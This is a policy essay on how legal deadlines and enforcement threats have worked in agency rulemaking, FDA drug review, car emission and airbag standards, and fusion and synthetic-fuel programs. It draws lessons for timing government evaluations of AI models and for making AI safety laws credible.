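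The effect of deadlines is hard to isolate because Congress doesn't assign them at random. It tends to put them on important rules, which probably take longer anyway, so a simple comparison would make deadlines look less useful than they are. But *A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2019) links deadlines to periods when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Agencies may be more willing to act quickly then, which would make deadlines look more useful than they are. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (Bertelli and Doherty, 2019) studies rules with deadlines from 1995 to 2012 and argues that their timing depends on political feasibility and the agency's capacity.

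Some of the speed comes from consulting the public less. Normally an agency publishes a proposal, collects comments and then issues a final rule. An interim final rule takes effect immediately, and the agency asks for comments afterwards, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) explains. *Deadlines In Administrative Law* finds that agencies use interim final rules more often when they have a deadline. Atherley counted these rules as meeting the deadline, so some of the successes in that count are rules the public could not comment on beforehand.

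Deadlines also take staff away from other work. The 1986 toxic-waste law gave the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, a small federal health agency, many new tasks with deadlines. Its officials told GAO that they were moving people and money to these tasks from other health work that Congress had required without a deadline. The agency was still set to miss four of the five deadlines that GAO examined.

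Deadlines may also weaken the analysis behind a rule. Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* describes research by Shapiro and Morrall, who scored about a decade of the EPA's economic analyses. The analyses tended to be better when the EPA had more time to write them and the White House had more time to review them. Arthur Fraas, who spent decades in the White House office that does these reviews, recalled that under court deadlines reviewers could look only at the big issues, so smaller problems were more likely to get through.

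### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Drug review is a closer parallel to AI evaluation, because the reviewer has to decide whether one particular product is safe enough to sell. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency aims to decide on most applications within a fixed time. The goal was at first twelve months for an ordinary drug and six for an important new treatment. The FDA later shortened the twelve months to ten. The FDA negotiates these goals with industry, and Congress endorses them, so they are a little less binding than a deadline in a statute.

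In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that FDA approvals had begun to bunch up in the weeks before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, looking at what happened once patients were taking them.

The drugs approved near the deadline did worse than other drugs on three measures. Their odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high. Their odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high, and the odds that the manufacturer would discontinue at least one form of the drug were 3.3 times as high. As a hypothetical example, if 2 percent of other drugs were withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 10 percent of the drugs approved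 near the deadline were withdrawn.

The estimates were very imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. The 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect could have been small or very large. FDA staff replied in the journal that the data contained errors and that the conclusions did not hold up after correction. Carpenter's team revised the data and maintained that the association remained. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues in the American Journal of Political Science again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems.

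Even if the association is real, the deadline may not be the whole cause. An easy application may be approved in half the time, while a difficult one is likely to take nearly all of it, so some of the drugs approved at the last minute may have been riskier from the start. But time pressure very likely has some effect, since a reviewer who has to decide by Friday will sometimes approve a drug that another month of study would have ruled out.

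The FDA can meet its review-time goal by refusing the application or asking the company for more evidence. The bunching of approvals suggests these options don't fully remove the pressure to approve, perhaps because a refusal brings complaints from the company and from patients waiting for the drug.

### Why agencies obey judges more often

Agencies in Atherley's data met nearly 80 percent of court-ordered dates, compared with 47 percent of statutory ones. Part of this gap arises because the Department of the Interior and the EPA, the two most punctual of the big agencies, had more than 500 of the nearly 600 court-ordered dates. The EPA alone met almost 90 percent of its court-ordered dates and 64.5 percent of its statutory ones, a smaller but still large gap.

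One reason is that officials risk more by ignoring a judge than by ignoring Congress. A judge who has set a date can call officials back to explain a delay and can hold them or their agency in contempt. Wu finds that fines are exceedingly rare and that judges have briefly jailed federal officials in only four known cases, but the possibility of either probably deters open defiance. Congress can't in practice sue an agency that misses a statutory date, and Atherley notes that often nobody else has legal standing to sue either.

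Court dates are also more realistic, because the agency often helps to choose them. The FDA missed several deadlines under a food-safety law, and in April 2013 a judge told it to propose new ones that it would meet, according to Farber and O'Connell. The agency may also have done years of work by the time a court sets a date. So the 80 percent figure partly measures how well agencies can predict their finish dates once they are nearly done.

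One workplace rule shows both effects. In 1993 a union and Public Citizen petitioned the Occupational Safety and Health Administration for stricter limits on hexavalent chromium, a hazardous compound used in dyes and anti-corrosion coatings. The agency agreed to write a rule and then did little. A lawsuit in 1997 failed, but a second one succeeded in 2002, and the parties settled on a timetable. After almost ten years without much progress, the agency finished the rule in a little over three, publishing the proposal by October 2004 and the final version by February 2006, both on time.

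Courts can also enforce dates for physical work. Mastrodimos cites a 2018 decision that upheld an order requiring the Department of Energy to remove at least a ton of plutonium from South Carolina within two years.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute complains that this kind of enforcement lets environmental groups decide which of the EPA's duties come first, because they can easily win suits over missed clean-air deadlines. People who don't share its view of the EPA can still see the problem, since a judge deciding one case can't weigh the missed deadline against the agency's other duties.

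Court deadlines may also make reviews hastier. Porat compared 72 major EPA rules submitted for White House review between 1995 and 2011, of which 47 had court deadlines and 25 had statutory ones. The White House spent an average of 30 days reviewing rules with court deadlines and 53 days reviewing those with statutory deadlines. The EPA also went from proposal to final rule about 300 days faster under court deadlines, but with so few rules and so much variation, that difference could be due to chance. Shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse, and Porat did not measure the quality of the rules.

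Wu suggests instead that courts review an agency's rule less strictly if the agency met its deadline. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* says that some courts already relax their review when an agency is under a deadline, but Wu searched federal appeals cases and found only 2 of 103 that suggested this. An agency could also rush out a poor rule and then escape scrutiny. Wu acknowledges this risk, and thinks the idea suits agencies that are short of resources, not ones that disagree with Congress about what the rule should do.

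### A fixed window for evaluating an AI model

A law that requires government testing before release, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would, could set a time limit on the tests. Without a limit, a slow evaluator could keep a safe model off the market indefinitely, but a limit would probably put evaluators under some of the pressure that the FDA faces.

The effect of a deadline depends heavily on what happens if the evaluator hasn't finished. If the developer may release the model after 90 days unless the government objects, the developer gains by answering questions slowly, and an understaffed evaluator lets dangerous models through. If the law instead forbids release until the government approves, each delay costs the developer money, and the evaluator will come under pressure to approve on thin evidence. It would help to let evaluators meet the deadline by saying that the developer hasn't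 yet shown the model to be safe and listing the missing tests. The FDA's experience suggests that they would use this option less often than they should.

The evaluator's 90 days should start only when the developer has provided the model and all the access needed for the tests. Otherwise, the evaluator could spend half that time waiting. The evaluator also needs enough staff to test several models at once, since competing companies may well submit theirs in the same month. Fees from developers could pay for this, as they do at the FDA, but an evaluator that depends on fees may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them.

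A missed danger would also be harder to correct after a developer has published a model's weights. The FDA can add a warning to a drug or get it withdrawn, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. There is therefore a good argument for a longer review window, or no automatic release, when a developer plans to publish the weights.

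Lawsuits would probably push evaluators to work faster. A developer whose model is stuck in review can easily show a judge that the delay is costing it money. Someone who fears harm from a hasty approval would find it much harder to show an injury before anything had gone wrong. Legislators who want courts to enforce the review window could therefore also let outsiders challenge an approval granted before the required tests were complete.

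An evaluator could also check for the pattern that Carpenter's team reported. It would record how much of the window was left when it cleared each model, then compare the serious problems that emerged in models cleared in the last few days of the window with those in models cleared earlier. There might be too few models for a firm answer in the first years, but a large difference would be a reason to lengthen the window.

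## Whether firms must believe the threat: car emissions and airbags

A deadline for reviewing drugs or testing AI models puts pressure on officials, but a deadline for a company works only if the company expects to suffer for missing it. The usual penalty, a ban on selling the product, can hurt the public almost as much as the company. Two American requirements from around 1970 make a useful comparison because they applied to the same carmakers. Under the emission standards, almost all carmakers began installing catalytic converters in 1975, the year Congress had originally chosen. The airbag requirement was set for 1973, but airbags did not become mandatory in all new cars until 1997.

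### The limits and the first refusal

The 1970 Clean Air Act gave carmakers until model year 1975 to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90 percent, and until 1976 to do the same for nitrogen oxides. In June 1971 the EPA turned the 1975 requirements into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. The baseline was 1970 cars, which already had some controls, so the limits amounted to cuts of about 95 and 96 percent from a car with none. Cars had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles.

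The most promising solution was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system that holds a metal such as platinum on a ceramic surface. As hot exhaust flows over the metal, unburned fuel and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. The early type of converter, called an oxidation catalyst, does little to reduce nitrogen oxides.

The table gives the limits in grams per mile. Most of the figures come from the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973).

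| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limits, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| National interim limits, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| California limits, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Full requirement of the 1970 Act | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

The Act let the EPA suspend the 1975 limits once, for one year, if a company met four conditions, including proof that effective technology was unavailable. Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) soon followed. On May 12 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused all five.

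He had little direct evidence that the companies could comply. The EPA had data on 500 test cars, but only one had met both limits, and no car had run for 50,000 miles. His staff therefore took each company's results at 4,000 miles, adjusted them for such things as lead in the fuel, and multiplied them by a factor for wear. Ford's factor was about 0.8, which meant its cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, whose feasibility study the EPA had to consider, had used 2.5. A hypothetical car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles by the EPA's factor and pass easily, but 0.75 grams by the Academy's factor and fail.

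Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art* that part of the difficulty was the 1969 antitrust settlement, which barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls, so nobody knew how far the technology had come. The EPA found out by holding hearings between 1972 and 1975 and by issuing subpoenas, including to catalyst makers, whose data covered 116 of the 500 test cars. These suppliers would profit if the government enforced the law, so they had less reason than the carmakers to call the technology unready.

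### What the court thought of the threat

Four of the companies sued, and in February 1973 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the decision back to the EPA. Its opinion, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, is largely about what happens when a government makes a threat it doesn't want to carry out.

George Allen, an EPA enforcement official, had argued for refusing the suspension because the EPA could still relax the limits later if nobody could meet them. If it granted a suspension that turned out to be unnecessary, it could not recover the lost year of cleaner cars.

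The judges thought the EPA administrator had it backwards, and that wrongly refusing a year's delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one. The Academy had estimated that the delay would add little pollution, since 1974 cars already emitted 80 percent less hydrocarbons and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than cars without controls. A strict limit could even increase pollution if the new cars drove so badly that people kept their old ones. A mistaken refusal could also do great economic damage, because about one American job in seven depended on the production of cars. In theory the EPA could have shut the industry down, but the court wrote that this authority "would undoubtedly never be exercised". Senator Muskie, the law's main sponsor, had told the Senate that he expected Congress to step in before that happened.

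The court also worried about Ford, which seemed to be ahead of GM because GM had concentrated on a less effective type of catalyst. If GM couldn't comply when production of 1975 cars began, the government would probably relax the limits to a level GM could reach. By then Ford would have equipped its factories to build cleaner cars, which would have to compete with GM cars that accelerated better and used less fuel. The judges saw no remedy for the harm a late reprieve would do to the company that had taken the law most seriously.

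The court did not reject forcing technology altogether. It agreed that the EPA could rely on predicted progress instead of waiting for a finished device, provided the agency could show that its method was reliable. It was also inclined to accept that some models might disappear, as long as buyers could still get enough new cars. Threatening a few high-powered models is more believable than threatening to close the industry, because a government can let those models disappear without putting a large part of the workforce out of a job. The court also argued that a limited escape valve makes a strict law easier to enforce. It described the 1976 requirements as an absolute judgment by Congress.

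### Converters in California first

After more hearings, Ruckelshaus suspended the limits on April 11, 1973. He considered effectively requiring converters on every 1975 car, requiring them on some cars, or setting interim limits that needed no converters. He chose to require them on some cars, and set California's limits low enough that he expected every new passenger car sold there to need one. Californians bought about 10 percent of the country's new cars.

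His main concern was manufacturing. A company that had never mass-produced converters might run short of parts or make them badly, and if it was fitting them to every car it sold, one fault could stop all its factories. In California, each company could practice for a year on a smaller number of cars. The state also had its own system for enforcing emission rules, and Los Angeles had the worst car pollution in the country.

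The companies disagreed about whether this was wise. All of them said the technology was not ready for the full limits, but Ford and GM thought a limited introduction was feasible. They proposed limits for California that they said would require converters on every model. Chrysler expected many of the converters to fail in customers' cars, leaving it to pay for recalls.

Ruckelshaus thought that most models could meet the interim limits in the rest of the country without converters. *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004) reports that almost all carmakers installed oxidation catalysts in 1975 anyway. So the technology arrived on time even though the limits it was meant to meet were delayed. The interim limits were probably a large part of the reason. They halved the permitted emissions of hydrocarbons and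 carbon monoxide in a single year, so a company that had won its suspension still had to cut emissions substantially.

### When the original limits took effect

The 1976 requirements were less absolute than the court had assumed. The national limits did not change between 1975 and 1976, and the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits stayed the same until 1980. In the 1977 amendments, Congress gave the companies more time and raised the future nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 grams to 1.0. Resources' *Clean Air Amendments of 1977* reports that standards had already been missed, deadlines moved and enforcement held up in court.

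| Original limit | Original model year | Model year it took effect nationally |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons, 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide, 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some cars until after 1982 |
| Nitrogen oxides, 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 |

The EPA waived the carbon monoxide limit for about a third of 1981 and 1982 gasoline cars, allowing them to emit up to 7 grams per mile. The nitrogen oxide limit took effect 18 years late, and only after Congress restored it in 1990.

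California's limits suggest that engineering was not the only obstacle. The state limited hydrocarbons to 0.41 grams from 1977, three years before the rest of the country, and nitrogen oxides to 0.4 grams from 1982, twelve years before. Carmakers sold cars there under both limits. However, from 1980 on California allowed more carbon monoxide than the national limit, and reducing all three pollutants at once is harder than reducing two. Carmakers may also have been able to give special attention to cars for one state.

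To control all three, carmakers turned to the three-way catalyst, which also breaks down nitrogen oxides. It works well only within a narrow range of air-fuel mixtures, so the car needs an exhaust sensor and electronics to adjust the mixture. Chen and colleagues report estimates that emission controls added roughly $875 to $1,350 to the cost of a 1981 car, in 2002 dollars. These costs fell slightly from 1981 to 1994, while the national limits did not change.

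### The airbag requirement

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, issued its rule in 1970. Cars had to protect people without any action on their part, starting with the front seats in July 1973, a deadline that had been pushed back several months, and extending to every seat in July 1974. The rule set a performance standard, which engineers would test by crashing a car into a barrier at up to 30 miles per hour and measuring the effects on a dummy. But the secretary of transportation, John Volpe, had made it clear that he had airbags in mind (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*).

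GM put airbags in 1,000 Chevrolets for the 1973 model year. It then ordered 100,000 sets of crash sensors and offered airbags as an option on some models from 1974 to 1976, but sold only about 10,000 cars with them. Ford preferred the interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. NHTSA had accepted this as an alternative in October 1971. Drivers disliked the interlock, but even those who wanted to avoid it bought few airbags from GM. GM gave up on airbags and joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule.

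In 1981, under President Ronald Reagan, NHTSA canceled the requirement for automatic protection. The Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983, and the next year NHTSA brought the requirement back in stages, starting with 10 percent of 1987 models and reaching all 1990 models. Companies could comply with automatic seat belts instead of airbags, but Chrysler made airbags standard in all its American-built cars in 1988, and Ford began adding them the following year. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring driver and passenger airbags in all cars built from September 1997 and all light trucks built from September 1998.

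That was 24 years after the original date. The 1991 law is also poor evidence that Congress could force the technology when NHTSA couldn't, since carmakers were already installing airbags. Lee and colleagues cite John Graham, an earlier historian of the subject, who thought carmakers did this mostly because customers had become willing to pay for safety.

### Credibility or complexity

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, argue that the two requirements turned out differently because of politics and the way agencies carried them out. They reject the idea that airbags were more complex or more expensive to adopt. As Lee and colleagues summarize the argument, the EPA's threat was more credible. NHTSA could postpone its own airbag standard, so carmakers had to persuade only one agency, whereas delaying the emission limits by more than a year required an act of Congress.

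Judges also made NHTSA's threats less believable. Companies could challenge its standards in court before they took effect, and Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* describes the agency's losses in these cases as devastating. By the mid-1980s NHTSA had largely stopped writing rules and was recalling defective cars instead. When it returned to rulemaking, it mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing. Mashaw and Harfst think that deferring to the industry's timetable may have led to deaths. The emission limits were safer from such lawsuits because Congress had written the 90 percent cuts into law.

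Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat technology as a "black box". The industry had an airbag by 1973 and a converter by 1975, but a device that exists may still be far from ready for millions of cars, especially if carmakers and outside suppliers have to develop it together. Early airbags were controversial partly because of doubts about their safety for people sitting out of position, which is a good reason not to treat GM's first airbag as proof that the problem was solved.

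Still, emission control was not simple. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) describes a converter as the work of many firms, which supplied the ceramic, coatings, precious metals and casing. Suppliers also need to believe the threat, because a chemical company will build a catalyst plant only if it expects that carmakers will have to buy catalysts. GM's experience with its 100,000 sensor sets gave suppliers little reason to invest in airbags. *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011) uses patent records to show that both carmakers and suppliers invented under the emission standards.

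Lee, Hounshell and Veloso also counted patents for both technologies. They estimated how active inventors were each year, after adjusting for the total number of car patents and the cost of the required equipment. The table shows some of their estimates, converted into multiples of a reference level. The reference years differ between columns, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| Year of application | Airbags | Seat belts | Emission controls |
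|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1973 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 1974 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 1976 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

Airbag patenting was high while companies faced a 1973 deadline but collapsed after it passed. Seat-belt patenting rose as the interlock became an accepted way to comply. Inventors kept working on emission controls even though those deadlines had also slipped, perhaps because the interim limits were in force and stricter ones were still in the law.

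This pattern fits the credibility explanation well, but it doesn't rule out the other one. Companies might have stopped working on airbags because the early ones sold badly. The estimates for single years also reflect anything else that happened in those years, such as the oil crisis. One result counts against the credibility explanation, since the cost of required equipment predicted patenting for airbags but not for emission controls. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the lack of new emission rules in the 1980s, which is plausible, though they proposed it after seeing the result.

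Two cases are too few to separate these causes cleanly. Credibility probably mattered a great deal, but the EPA's advantage was a matter of degree, because Congress also gave way. The more practical difference may be that carmakers who won more time on emissions still had to meet a demanding interim limit, while those who escaped the airbag rule could keep selling cars with ordinary seat belts.

### A small model of a threat

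A simple calculation helps to explain why a company might ignore a law with a severe penalty. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. Let C be the cost of the research, and s the amount by which research raises the company's chance of complying. Let F be its loss if the government shuts it out of the market, and e the chance that the government actually does so when the company fails. On average the research saves the company e × s × F, so it is worth doing if

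e × s × F > C.

Suppose F is $1,000 million, s is 0.5 and C is $100 million. The company should do the research if e is more than 0.2. If the research cost $300 million, e would have to exceed 0.6. If it cost $100 million but raised the chance of success by only 0.1, the company would just break even with certain enforcement, so no threat of this size would make the research worthwhile if the chance of success were any lower.

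In practice e depends on what other companies do. If everyone fails, enforcement means shutting down the industry, so e is very low. If a rival succeeds, customers can buy from it, so the government can be strict. Suppose there are two companies, neither can comply without research, and e is 0.05 if both fail but 0.6 if only one does. Each company's research succeeds half the time, independently of the other's. The table gives one company's average cost in millions of dollars, including research.

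| | Rival does research | Rival does none |
|---|---|---|
| Company does research | 262.5 | 125 |
| Company does none | 325 | 50 |

If the rival does research, the company should too, because being the only one to fail is dangerous. If the rival does none, the company should also do none, because the government will almost certainly let both of them off. In either situation, neither company gains by changing course alone. But doing nothing costs them only $50 million each, instead of $262.5 million, so they would like to agree on it. This is a good reason to stop competitors from coordinating their research or jointly telling regulators that a standard is impossible, as the 1969 settlement did. In the model, a company will do the research if it thinks its rival has more than about a 27 percent chance of succeeding.

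The economist Dennis Yao formalized this idea for car emissions in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (1988). *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) summarizes his result that an industry will do too little research if it chooses that research jointly and the regulator can neither commit to a standard nor tell how much the industry could achieve. The less the industry invents, the more reasonable it looks for the regulator to relax the standard.

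Puller adds competition to the problem. In his model, the regulator announces a standard, companies do research, and the regulator then revises the standard based on what they achieve. A company with a cheap way to comply may want a strict standard because it will raise its rivals' costs more than its own. Whirlpool, for example, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency rules. With enough rivalry, a regulator who is free to change the standard can get more invention than one who must keep it, because companies compete to influence the final rule.

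Both forces seem to have influenced the carmakers. Ford and GM proposed California limits that would have been harder on Chrysler than on themselves. But Ford also applied for a suspension, so its lead was not large or valuable enough for it to want the full limits enforced.

Another model from the same period, in Kleit's *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (1988), concerns who should hold the power to grant relief. A regulator always wants to enforce the standard, but a president who cares about the whole economy would rather relax it if the company has done too little. The company doesn't know whether the president is strong enough to overrule the regulator. If the government cares about the future almost as much as the present, the company does the research only if it puts the chance of a strong president below a cut-off of between 43 and 55 percent, depending on costs.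 If the government is very short-sighted, as it might be just before an election, the cut-off falls to between 15 and 20 percent. Kleit concludes that a government may have to be less "reasonable" to make such a law work.

Kleit also finds that a company that decides to miss the standard will miss it by a lot. The government would insist that a company fix a near miss, because the fix is cheap, but a company that has done almost nothing can present the government with a crisis. Chrysler's behavior partly fits this. Chen and colleagues report that it spent only 10 to 16 percent as much on emission research as GM and Ford, and that people suspected it of stalling. But it was also smaller and had less money to invest.

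### Would a government halt a leading AI developer?

A law that threatens to stop a leading AI company from training or releasing its next model raises the same doubt about whether the government would enforce it. That depends partly on what enforcement would stop. The emission limits applied to every new car, so enforcing them would have left companies that missed them with no new cars to sell. If an AI company can't release a new model, its customers can keep using the old one. The company would lose sales and perhaps its lead, but few people would lose their jobs in the first months. In that respect, the government could block a new AI model more easily than it could have stopped GM from selling cars.

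Military and economic rivalry makes the threat harder to believe. In 1975, the United States had no reason to fear that a hostile government would gain a decisive advantage by building dirtier cars. A president who sees superintelligence as a race to be won, as Donald Trump does, would be very reluctant to stop the leading company, especially if the safety problem looked uncertain and the foreign competitor looked close. A developer that expected the government to rescue it on national security grounds might rationally spend little on meeting a safety standard.

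The threat to halt a company is also more believable when it has capable rivals. If three American companies were at the frontier and two met the standard, the government could halt the third without giving up the country's lead. If only one company was at the frontier, halting it would put that lead at much greater risk, so the most advanced developer may have the least reason to fear the law. If every company at the frontier failed, the government would probably postpone the standard.

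In the two-company model, a shared technical problem, such as the lack of any reliable way to prove that an AI model is safe, gives a company more reason to do research once its rival has begun. Suppose both companies' research succeeds or fails together, because the problem either has a solution or doesn't. A company that does research alongside its rival then faces an average cost of $125 million, while one that leaves the work to its rival still faces $325 million. The government will probably excuse both companies if the problem has no solution, but if it has one, the company that didn't look for it will be the only one to fail. Getting the first company to start is harder, since both would still prefer that neither did. Public funding for an independent group could do this if it gave companies reason to expect that somebody would find a solution.

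A smaller penalty may also work better than a larger one if it is more likely to be enforced. In the example, a $1 billion loss with a 5 percent chance of enforcement is an average threat of $50 million, and a company would spend at most $25 million on research to avoid it. A $300 million fine with a 90 percent chance of enforcement would justify spending up to $135 million. The maximum fines in California's and New York's frontier AI laws are far below this range. Even if the state were certain to collect it, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would justify at most $500,000 of research to avoid one violation, with s at 0.5. A fine that grows with a company's revenue is a more serious threat, and it would be easier for officials to impose than a shutdown. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide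 annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company that pays the fine can keep selling a dangerous model, so fines suit moderate harms better than catastrophic ones.

Legislators would also have to protect companies in Ford's position. Suppose one developer spends a year building safeguards that make its model slower and more likely to refuse requests, and the government then relaxes the standard because a rival isn't ready. The careful developer has paid for the safeguards and lost customers, so it has less reason to comply early next time. To avoid this, the government could grant relief only to companies that need it and charge them at least as much as they saved by not complying. It could also copy the California approach and require the new safeguards for part of the market first, for instance for models that carry out laboratory research in biology. Enforcing a rule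 for a tenth of the market would make it easier to convince companies that the government will enforce it for the rest.

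## Whether a law can schedule an invention

When Congress passed the 1970 car standards, engineers were already developing catalytic converters. Other laws have set dates for technology that was much further from everyday use. Most set arrival goals, which usually carry no penalty, and the four in the table all fell far short.

| Technology and year of the law | Goal | Closest working example at the time | Penalty | Result |
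|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion, 1980 | Engineering device by 1990, demonstration plant around 2000 | Experiments that used more energy than they released | None | Nobody built either one |
| Synthetic fuel, 1980 | 500,000 barrels a day by 1987, 2 million by 1992 | Commercial plants in South Africa | None | Less than a tenth of the 1987 goal |
| Unmanned vehicles, 2000 | A third of deep-strike aircraft by 2010, a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015 | Remotely piloted surveillance aircraft | None | No deep-strike drones in service by 2010, and the Army far short in 2015 |
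| Cellulosic fuel, 2007 | 100 million gallons in 2010, rising to 16 billion in 2022 | Pilot and demonstration plants | Fuel companies had to buy credits | None in 2010, about 4 percent of the goal in 2022 |

### Fusion by 1990

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. A magnetic fusion reactor has to heat a gas to about 180 million degrees Fahrenheit and hold it at sufficient density for at least a second. GAO's *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983) reports that some devices had reached 144 million degrees but did not hold the gas densely enough or long enough. Others had come close to the required density and time but were too cool. No device had met all the conditions at once, so nobody had shown that fusion power was scientifically feasible.

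Congress was more optimistic in the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, which called for an engineering device by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. The device had to achieve at least a burning plasma, in which fusion reactions provide most of the heat. The plant had to be big enough for engineers to design a commercial one from it, though its electricity could be expensive. According to the act, progress was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers". In *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*, President Jimmy Carter (1980) mentioned "considerable confidence" that scientists could achieve a controlled reaction.

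If money was the obstacle, the act did little to remove it. Congress thought the program needed 25 percent more money in 1982, another 25 percent in 1983, and a doubled budget within seven years. But the act authorized spending only for fiscal 1981 and left the rest to later budgets. On Congress's schedule, funding would have risen from a base of $394 million to $616 million in 1983 and $788 million in 1988. In 1983 it was $466 million, 24 percent short, because of cuts across the government. By April 1983 the Department of Energy no longer planned to build the device or the demonstration plant, and intended to build one reactor of intermediate performance instead.

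That reactor was never built either. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes the act as a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort whose provisions the government never carried out. Around 1990 an advisory committee proposed 2025 as the new date for a demonstration plant, assuming the annual budget would rise to $620 million by 1996. Congress provided $244 million that year and told the department to stop organizing the program around a schedule. Yet the U.S. Code's *Congressional findings and declaration of policy* (2024) still contains the original goals for 1990 and the turn of the century.

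It is unclear what more funding would have achieved. Dean, who worked for an organization that promotes fusion, thinks a proposed reactor that Congress didn't fund in the 1990s would probably have reached ignition by 2004. But funded projects also took longer than expected. The department hoped that by 1986 its large test reactor at Princeton would release as much energy as it consumed. The reactor's best experiments, in 1994, released about a quarter as much. A European machine reached about two-thirds in 1997. In December 2022, a fusion experiment released more energy than it delivered to its target for the first time, but it used lasers, not the magnetic method that Congress had scheduled. So Congress was probably wrong that money was the only barrier, and full funding might have produced a better experiment by 1990 but not a power plant by 2000.

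### Synthetic fuel and the price of oil

A few months before the fusion act, the same Congress passed the *Energy Security Act* (1980), which set production goals for synthetic fuel, or oil and gas made from materials such as coal, shale and tar sands. The goals were the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Unlike fusion, synthetic fuel did not require a scientific breakthrough. Germany had made fuel from coal during the Second World War, and South Africa was doing so commercially. But American companies had not built such plants on the scale Congress wanted.

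The act created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a government investment bank that could offer private companies loans, loan guarantees and price guarantees. It could eventually receive up to $88 billion. Congress had appropriated about $14.9 billion by mid-1982, according to the congressional brief *Synthetic Fuels Corporation and National Synfuels Policy* (Rothberg, 1981, updated 1983).

Even with the larger sum, the plan would have needed a great deal of private money. Writing in Resources in 1986, Hans Landsberg estimated that a plant producing 50,000 barrels a day, which nobody had built, would cost $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion. The 1987 goal required ten such plants, for a total of $35 billion to $45 billion, and the 1992 goal required forty, for $140 billion to $180 billion. Landsberg thought the production target had distorted the whole program, because the government should have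 been trying to learn which methods worked.

The Corporation's board decided in February 1982 that the targets would be difficult to meet, and chose to support a variety of technologies instead of maximizing early output. Rothberg judged that even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement. According to GAO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development*, the Corporation had by then signed contracts for two projects with a combined output of 9,500 barrels a day. It hoped to support about twelve projects producing 132,000 barrels a day, which would have met only about a quarter of the 1987 goal.

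Companies had planned their projects assuming that oil prices would stay high, and many withdrew when prices began to fall in 1982. Industry officials also told GAO that the plants needed too much capital and that a new tax law had reduced their expected returns.

The biggest plant to reach production was Great Plains in North Dakota, which turned coal into gas with a loan guarantee from the Department of Energy. GAO put its cost at $2.07 billion. Its planned output of 137.5 million cubic feet a day was equivalent to about 23,000 barrels of oil, according to *Synthetic Fuels* (1984). The plant began commercial production in late 1984. In August 1985 its owners withdrew from the project and defaulted on a federal loan of $1.54 billion, GAO reported.

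The machinery at Great Plains worked well. By 1987, studies had found that the best operating level was 152.5 million cubic feet a day, 11 percent above the design level. But according to GAO, the plant was selling gas at $3.82 per million British thermal units, while gas from wells averaged $1.81. It could charge that much only because pipeline companies had signed contracts to buy all its gas at a controlled price. At its best operating level, the plant produced the equivalent of about 25,500 barrels of oil a day, or 5 percent of the 1987 goal. The other subsidized plants were much smaller.

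Congress dropped the production target in 1984, and in December 1985 Ronald Reagan signed a law that abolished the Corporation in April 1986. The original act had said it would not close before September 1992. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the United States was importing 7.6 million barrels of oil a day in 1990, up from 6 million in 1973.

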